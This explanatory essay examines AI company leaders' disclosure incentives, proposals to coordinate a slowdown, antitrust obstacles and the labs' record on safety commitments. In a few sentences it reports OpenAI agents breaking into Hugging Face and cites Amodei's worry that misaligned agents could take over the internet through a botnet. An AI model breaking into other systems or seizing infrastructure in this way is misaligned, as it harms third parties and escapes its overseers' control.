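Outsiders in the example can see whether a leader is hiding something, which they often can't in real life. If they misjudge one leader in four, punishing some who shared and excusing some who didn't, the penalty needed to get the opportunistic leader to share rises from just above 1 to just above 2. If they are wrong 40 percent of the time, it has to exceed 5. If they are wrong half the time, no penalty works, because leaders who share are punished as often as those who guard. Better inspection can therefore be as useful as a harsher penalty.

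The example also treats outsiders as a single person. Suppose instead that there are five groups, and that one attack is enough to spoil the result. If each group independently has a 90 percent chance of responding constructively, the chance that none of them attacks is about 59 percent. The wary leader needs a chance above two thirds, and so stays silent even though each group would probably respond constructively.

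Different audiences may also read the same message differently. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET brief on costly signals, was on OpenAI's board at the time. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the brief criticised the hype that ChatGPT had created and praised Anthropic, which had at first decided not to release its chatbot Claude. Futurism, citing The New York Times, reports that Altman reprimanded Toner and said the brief put OpenAI at risk during a federal investigation. The brief was meant to help policymakers judge companies' intentions, but Altman worried about how it would look to the investigators.

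Leaders don't always stay in charge. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors removed Altman. He came back after staff threatened to leave en masse, and only one of the four directors stayed on the new board, according to Fortune (2024). Outsiders who had counted on the old directors to restrain Altman had to start again. Investors may also replace a chief executive, or make openness too difficult for one who wants it. Jervis saw the same difficulty with states, whose leaders cannot bind their successors.

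### Telling wary and opportunistic leaders apart

Outsiders can best distinguish a wary leader from an opportunistic one during a period when they reliably treat disclosure well but don't punish silence. The wary leader should share more, while the opportunistic one should keep withholding information. Leaders' behaviour reveals less when outsiders attack them whatever they do, because both kinds then withhold information, or when there is a well-aimed penalty for silence, because both kinds then share.

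Outsiders could run a smaller version of this test by offering leaders a way to share findings privately. An evaluator might promise not to publish a company's embarrassing results, or a regulator might promise not to use them in court. A leader who mainly fears bad publicity has good reason to accept. If the leader still holds back findings that could delay a release, fear of critics is a less likely explanation. But the offer would have to be credible, because a wary leader who had seen outsiders break such promises might also refuse.

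Timing can also help show whether a backlash caused a company's silence. Goldman gave two recent examples of companies being less open. In March 2025 Google released a model weeks before publishing its safety documentation, and in April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not advanced enough to need one. Both happened before the backlash against Anthropic in May, so that backlash can't explain them.

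Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found a wider decline in its 2025 transparency index. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. Among the six companies scored every year, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025. Fear of critics or stronger competition could have caused these declines. The public mood can't be the whole explanation, because AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first over the same period.

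Anthropic's conduct after its own backlash is more informative. It kept publishing reports of its models' misbehaviour in 2026, even after critics had attacked one candid report. Either the criticism did Anthropic less harm than the example assumes, or its leaders valued openness enough to put up with it.

OpenAI now faces a similar test. If it publishes less after the California lawsuit but gives its outside assessors the same findings in private, the most likely reason would be that it fears public attack. If it also withholds the findings from the assessors, even though they have kept its information confidential, reassurance probably won't be enough to get it to share them.

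## Whether rival companies can agree to slow down

Critics cannot make a chief executive less afraid of rivals by being gentle. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that going slower would buy much-needed time but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. A credible agreement would let the companies slow down together if they would all prefer a slower race (an assurance game). The agreement would also need penalties if some companies would rather win than share a slower race (a prisoner's dilemma).

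### The employees' petition

Gao signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' petition for tools to slow AI development if necessary. It came out on July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Company leaders signed it as well as staff, including Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

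The signatories didn't say what the tools should be, and their comments show how much they disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

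The Irish Times reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the industry was building AI too quickly.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, four days after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also thought that agents as badly misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

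He had not supported a pause in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so he thought researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. By 2026 he believed that even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
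2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

Amodei wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order, but the second depends heavily on the first. A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have too, and an evaluator inside each company could confirm it.

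Verification is much harder between countries. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains that Amodei proposed four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The nuclear powers faced a similar problem in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground, where they could not detect tests from a distance. The difficulty of verification is a serious objection to a speed limit with China, but a weaker one to an agreement among American companies that let evaluators inside.

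The same commentary describes a mathematical model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on how far apart the players are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of the AI, and how likely the prize is to exist. Sometimes both players pause, and sometimes both race. Sometimes both would like to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage. And sometimes the leader pauses while the trailing player sprints to catch up. In the model, restricting the trailing player's supply of chips doesn't end this sprint, but convincing that player that a catastrophe would do it great harm does. The commentary applies this to China, though the trailing player could also be an American company a few months behind Anthropic.

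### Support from rivals, rejection from governments

Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay within two days, though Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, points out that they endorsed "variations" of the plan. Altman agreed to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, but he soon differed with Amodei over regulation. Amodei had written that regulation was the most effective way to slow down, because it would also cover companies that refused to cooperate. On September 15, at a conference in San Francisco, Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace their technology safely without regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*.

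Zuckerberg responded without endorsing the plan. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, since customers won't buy a dangerous product. The Hugging Face break-in fits this argument poorly, because OpenAI's agents harmed another company rather than OpenAI's customers.

President Trump called fears about AI a hoax and rejected new rules. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. But later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump made clear he wanted little more. "I didn't want to do anything, because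 we're leading," he said, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord has four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

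The accord created no legal duties, and the companies face no penalty for ignoring it, though Trump called it "morally binding". NEPM notes that they were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. The signatories acknowledged that writing the steps into law might make sense later, but earlier the same day Trump had promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed starting with self-regulation, but backed by a credible threat of tougher measures.

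The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published some after its AI task force met with the companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its deadlines before an auditor has found anything.

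The Justice Department gave the accord a little more weight that same day. In guidance on corporate use of AI under existing law, it cited the accord and said companies should have rigorous internal controls, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). A company that had neglected those controls might have trouble explaining why to prosecutors after an accident. But the department insisted that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI.

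None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord could still help companies prepare for such a limit, because they agreed to meet regularly about safety standards and outside auditors could one day check promises about pace. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed down separately.

### Why the leaders changed their position

Conviction can explain much of what Amodei wrote in September, but not why he wrote it then. He had asked the Senate for controls on AI in 2023. In June 2026, a month before the break-in, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions with Treebeard, Tolkien's wise but slow tree, who takes a full day to say hello. That same month, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.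 In September, Amodei went further and wanted to use that option.

The break-in explains the timing better than Coxon's resignation does. Amodei cited the break-in as one of his two reasons, and Anthropic and Meta had reported similar but less severe incidents. On September 15 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks. Coxon's resignation on September 8 therefore came too late to have caused the talks. But fear of another break-in didn't stop OpenAI from starting to train a more powerful model in late August.

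Employee pressure probably affected how openly the leaders spoke. In the week that Coxon quit and workers pressed for a pause, Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his essay at the end of that week. The 3,800-word essay may have taken more than four days to write, but the public outcry made it a good time to publish, and Amodei had seen from the petition that senior people at rival companies might agree.

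Sceptics point to Anthropic's financial interest in a slowdown. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared, and Karpf notes that it was ahead of its rivals and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. A slowdown could protect that lead, and a reputation for caution could reassure investors. However, telling investors that the industry's products may soon be able to take over the internet was risky, and the essay led to a lawsuit within a week. Anthropic also announced its six-week delay after it had sold the shares, when it no longer needed to advertise the sale. Commercial interest seems to better explain why the leaders stopped short of a long pause than why they called for a slowdown.

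### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harms. Section 1 applies if two companies promise each other to slow down, because that is an agreement, but it does not stop a company from slowing down on its own.

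This is awkward for companies in an assurance game, because they would most naturally reassure each other by exchanging promises. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes a scheme in which a company tells its rivals when a model fails a safety test, and all of them pause until they have reduced the risk. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, which is a classic cartel practice.

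In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead argues that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to accept its help. That acceptance could turn a unilateral promise into an illegal agreement.

Other kinds of cooperation are safer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists many, including joint testing, reporting accidents to each other and sharing computing power for safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* separates the exchange of technical warnings from discussions of business plans. The table combines their arguments.

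| What rivals might do together | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defences | Low | Officials said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns |
| Test each other's released models | Low | Rivals learn little about unreleased products; OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 |
| Test each other's unreleased models | Uncertain | Tests may reveal capabilities and plans |
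| Set common safety standards | Uncertain | Standards can shut out competitors or limit product design |
| Agree on release dates, training budgets or a joint pause | High | The agreement directly restricts what companies produce |

Common standards can also make products worse. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to cut emissions more than the law required. AI companies that agreed not to exceed a shared minimum safety standard could face a similar charge.

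Lawyers disagree about whether safety could justify a joint slowdown. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output overall and helps competition. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies have hurt their own case by emphasizing a slowdown, because antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. In his view, they should have stressed shared safety procedures and treated slower releases as a side effect.

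In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could refuse to compete on price because competition would endanger the public. An expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said this ruling may stop judges from weighing safety against lost competition at all. If so, the companies would need to convince a court that a slowdown was good for competition, not just that it made AI safer.

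On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of their products. They asked for an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs had no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' support as acceptance. They say the companies knew the risk, since Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a legal waiver. They cite Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver as evidence of intent.

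The plaintiffs did not allege that the safety concerns were fake. Their claim that an agreement existed looks weaker. Altman and Musk praised a proposal, and Lehane's talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader deal to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Even a weak case can make a company's lawyers nervous about what its chief executive says next.

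### Whether the companies have won legal relief

Felstead proposes several remedies. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research from being automatically ruled illegal and from triple damages. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead would allow them when they respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, and the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. Congress could also exempt the sharing of AI safety information, as it did for information about cyber threats in 2015. Without a new law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could restore the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, or companies could ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which the department says how it views a particular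 plan.

Officials have been more willing to discuss guidance than an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines. But in September he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both an exemption and new regulations, because the two together would protect them from challengers, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Two days later Stanley Woodward, who then ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the division was considering new guidance and would meet any frontier developer that asked, though none had, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

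Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October 7 the companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. No exemption or guidance had appeared by mid-November, when experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were still debating whether companies needed either. Most of the experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help.

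Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption, which Asianet Newsable says went into the annual defence bill. It would let companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to take their data. Even if it becomes law, it would not allow them to agree to limit the pace of AI development.

Guidance tells companies when the government will leave them alone, but it does not stop consumers from suing, a weakness its supporters tend to overlook. Mondaq notes that a court might find the guidance persuasive but would not have to follow it. Only Congress could firmly protect companies that pause together. It could also impose the same limit on all of them by law, so they would not need to agree among themselves. That would avoid most of the antitrust problem, but Trump has rejected this kind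 of regulation.

### Whether outside hostility helps rivals cooperate

A shared threat can bring competitors together. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together in April 2026 to stop Chinese groups from copying their models. Each company stood to lose from copying, and none had to concede anything to the others. Public alarm had a similar effect in September, when the White House held a meeting to address Americans' fears about AI and the companies signed the accord there. Even Zuckerberg, who had not endorsed Amodei's essay, signed it, as did Amodei, whose company was suing over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply-chain threat.

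Pressure of this kind encourages companies to agree on whatever will satisfy the public with the least sacrifice. They offered the White House controls and auditors, and no company had to slow down. Rivals can also unite against their critics, as some of the industry's investors and executives did when they funded Leading the Future.

Anger at a single company gives the others less reason to cooperate. If customers and officials had treated the Hugging Face break-in as OpenAI's failure alone, its rivals could have won its customers without changing their own practices. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should instead behave as if the incident had happened to it. Critics who demand the same safeguards from every company make that advice easier to follow.

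Critics can also make restraint look risky to company leaders. David Sacks called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has a good point about who should set the rules, but a chief executive may conclude that offering to slow down with rivals invites a lawsuit and accusations of running a cartel, while continuing to race in silence avoids both.

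The leaders kept talking publicly about slowing down after the attacks. Eleven days after the consumers sued, Altman said on television that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in November. Each was describing what his own company would do, which antitrust law allows. The lawsuit may have discouraged joint promises, though the leaders had other reasons to act alone, including that there was no agreement to join.

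Separate pauses can build some trust between rivals, but they work less well when a company needs to know beforehand that the others will stop too. Embedded evaluators could help by publicly confirming that each company had kept its own promise. They would have to avoid passing one company's private plans to another, because courts can treat an arrangement through a go-between as an agreement. Critics who want a joint slowdown could support the narrow protection Felstead proposes while opposing a broad exemption that would let the companies decide for themselves what counts as safety.

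## Whether company leaders have kept their commitments

Rival AI companies that agreed to slow down would have to rely on each other's promises, and outsiders who cooperate with a company have to rely on that company's. Since 2023 the companies have made enough promises to have a track record. Most were voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law or court enforces.

When a company appears to break a promise, its leader may have lied about intending to keep it, or may have meant it and later changed course. The promise may also have been too vague for anyone to tell whether the company kept it. Outsiders have reason to stop dealing with a leader who lied, but they can protect themselves against vague wording by asking for a more specific promise.

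### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks with governments and each other, rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, and protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model.

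Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording, and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

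The companies scored 53.3 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, Anthropic was second with 80, and Apple was last with 13.3. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this area as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results, but only the lower figure fits the company scores they describe. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, at 34.4 percent. Secrecy is a poor excuse for low scores there, because a company that wants reports has good reason to advertise the reward.

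Some of the high scores are weak evidence that companies kept their commitments. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, so the promise hardly applied to them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

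The study's main limitation is that it measures published evidence. A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. They may also have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their models. The scores can't show what the commitments changed. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but a company that wants customers would do that anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 44.6 percent, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments fit the first group's existing practices better.

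OpenAI and Anthropic made a specific agreement that was easier to judge. In August 2024, they agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. They were the only two of the 16 companies to earn the point for sharing information with the government.

### The Seoul commitments and the Safety Index

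In May 2024, 16 companies made more promises at a summit in Seoul. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they said they would not develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. They also agreed to set thresholds for acceptable risk, and had until the next summit, in February 2025, to publish their safety policies.

Outsiders could easily check whether a policy existed. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most signatories had failed to meet every part of the promise, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from about the same time, lists 11 companies with published policies, though xAI's was a draft. Other signatories, such as the Chinese company 01.AI, had published nothing.

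The promise not to build dangerously risky systems is much harder to break, because each company decides how much risk is too much. OpenAI used similar discretion in applying its Seoul promise to publish safety tests of its frontier models. It excused the missing report on GPT-4.1 by saying the model was not a frontier model, but that excuse does not apply to Deep Research, a web research tool. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* points out that OpenAI released the tool weeks before its safety report, in which OpenAI called it a frontier model.

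The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026, several weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

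These grades cover safety in general, and the panel included outspoken critics of the industry such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. But anyone can check one of its findings against the companies' own documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. All four had also reversed earlier bans on military use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

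### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which would look for ways to control AI that is smarter than people. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means processing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike. In May 2024 both resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

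*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with about six people who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023, though another said it had existed from the start.

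OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. It later told US senators that it had always intended the computing power for safety work across the company and was still keeping the promise, but it gave no figures. The original announcement partly supports this account, because it said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. However, it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, a much narrower purpose than safety in general.

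The pledge was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect equal amounts of computing power each year or most of it in the fourth. OpenAI could still technically keep the promise, because the four years end in July 2027 and a fifth of the computing power it had secured in 2023 is small compared with what it uses now.

OpenAI's leaders may have meant in 2023 to give the team what it needed, so none of this proves that they lied. But they won credit for an impressive number without saying how they would measure it, and then refused chips to the team they had announced alongside it. Wang and colleagues' scores barely reflect this. Their study covered a period that included the team's collapse, yet OpenAI ranked first and received the point for advancing safety research.

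### Silencing former employees

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that included a clause against criticism. Kahn reports that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign or later broke the clause.

After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he had not known about the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed". He added that OpenAI had never used it, and promised to correct the paperwork and release any former employee who asked. OpenAI then told current and former staff that it would not cancel their shares, whatever they had signed. Senators asked whether it could still punish critics by excluding them from the sales in which staff turn their shares into cash. OpenAI repeated that it would not cancel shares, but didn't answer the question.

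OpenAI had never promised to let former staff speak, so the agreements did not break an explicit promise. They still damaged trust because they hid evidence that outsiders needed to judge the company's other promises. Altman's public statement does not establish whether he knew about the clause. Either he was paying little attention to a document that his company pressed on everyone who left, or he knew about the clause and lied in his apology.

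The outcry did not end the practice everywhere. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic now promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that no such clause will stop staff from raising safety concerns or from saying that the clause exists.

### The attempt to remove Altman

The most direct accusation of dishonesty against a company leader came from OpenAI's board. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with its members, but it gave the public almost no details. During the staff revolt that brought Altman back, Sutskever, who had voted to fire him and had told him the news, wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

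More of the board's reasons came out later. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei. The New Yorker's reporters summed up the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and Amodei both went on to found competing companies, which is a reason to treat their judgement of Altman with some care. But as senior colleagues, they could compare what he told different people, which outsiders cannot do.

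A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its powers, but that his conduct had not required his removal. The allegations are serious, but the public cannot check most of them because OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

The reversal is clearer evidence than the memos, and it shows more about power than character. OpenAI had said publicly that a nonprofit board controlled it. The board used its legal right to fire the chief executive, but it could not make the decision last once employees threatened to leave. Whether outsiders can count on a board to hold a leader to a promise depends partly on whether the board could survive a conflict with that leader.

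### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted AI models into safety levels, modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set stricter safeguards for each higher level. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with those safeguards. It also promised to define its tests for Level 4 before training any Level 3 model.

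Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The table lists the changes that matter most for its promises.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a broader case that a model is far from dangerous | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels |
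| May 2025 | Stopped requiring Level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats did not depend on theft |
| February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause alone, and added regular risk reports and public safety goals | Less careful rivals could take the lead |
| July 2026 | Shared unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, no longer with all regular staff | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

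In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, the company withdrew that commitment. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it did so because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier joined OpenAI's board on behalf of Open Philanthropy, led the rewrite of the policy.

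Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made it safe. Neither condition is met in a close race against even one careless rival, when outsiders would most want Anthropic to stop. Anthropic has said it may pause in other situations too, but it hasn't promised to.

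Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old promise always had an escape clause. At first this covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Many people still believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Karnofsky later accepted that the company was responsible for that impression.

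This was more like a change of mind than a lie. Anthropic had said from the start that it would revise the policy, and it withdrew the promise openly, before the hardest requirements took effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought this showed more integrity than silently breaking the promise later. Williams and Freund had never expected the pause to happen, and they also came to prefer honesty about it. They saw a further benefit in the change because Anthropic no longer has a reason to avoid admitting that a model is dangerous, which could have triggered a costly pause under the old policy.

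But Anthropic's main reason for the change is a weaker excuse, because the company knew in 2023 that it had rivals and that governments might not act. Outsiders most need a promise to stop when stopping would hurt the company, so the promise gives them little protection if the company can withdraw it at that point.

### A promise kept

The clearest example of a kept promise also comes from the same policy. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its Level 3 safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that its newest model would help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons. It had built classifiers, separate AI filters that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones.

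Anthropic acted although it was not sure that the model had crossed the threshold. The filters required work from teams across the company and sometimes annoyed customers by blocking harmless requests. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, it promised to keep these protections whatever its rivals do. The security half of Level 3 is less impressive, since Anthropic had narrowed that requirement in the same month it acted.

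### What explains which promises last

The leaders' characters explain little of this record. Sam Altman's OpenAI and Dario Amodei's Anthropic scored within four points of each other on the White House commitments, and each has kept some promises and retreated from others. Character may matter more to how a company retreats. Anthropic announced its change and published its reasons, while OpenAI told senators that its computing pledge had never meant what most people thought. Outsiders can plan better when a company warns them, but they still lose the safeguard.

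Outside attention explains the exit agreements well, since OpenAI abandoned them within weeks of the Vox report. But Kahn's report did not bring back the Superalignment team, and criticism of Anthropic's rewrite did not restore the promise to pause. The difference is probably in how much the companies had to give up. OpenAI said it had never used the threat against departing staff, so it lost little by dropping it, whereas setting aside a fifth of its computing power or pausing for a long time could have put a company behind its competitors.

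The best evidence that legal force explains which commitments are kept comes from two promises that the same companies made. They promised to publish safety policies and, in many cases, to pause if a model became too dangerous. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that require published policies, but no law requires the pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller policies as legal deadlines approached. Four of those five had weakened their pledges to pause. The law does not fully explain this difference, because publishing a document is also far easier than stopping work. Legal force still fits the record best of the three explanations, provided that whoever holds the legal power can use it, as OpenAI's board could not.

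A company may act cautiously even after withdrawing a promise to do so. In February 2026, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Yet that autumn both Anthropic and OpenAI held back some training on their own. Fear of an accident or of losing staff can evidently lead a company to do more than its written policy requires. But outsiders cannot rely on a pause that no company has promised, and they have no grounds for complaint when it ends.

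They can at least ask for promises that others can check. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and what would count as meeting it, apply only to companies it suits, and require those companies to report publicly on what they did. OpenAI's computing pledge would have been far easier to judge if the company had published how much computing power it allocated each year and to which teams. Altman's September 2026 pledge to admit outside evaluators should likewise specify what they may see and for how long. The White House accord of 2026 improves on the 2023 commitments by setting dates for its first steps, but the public will learn who met them only if the companies or the government publish the results.

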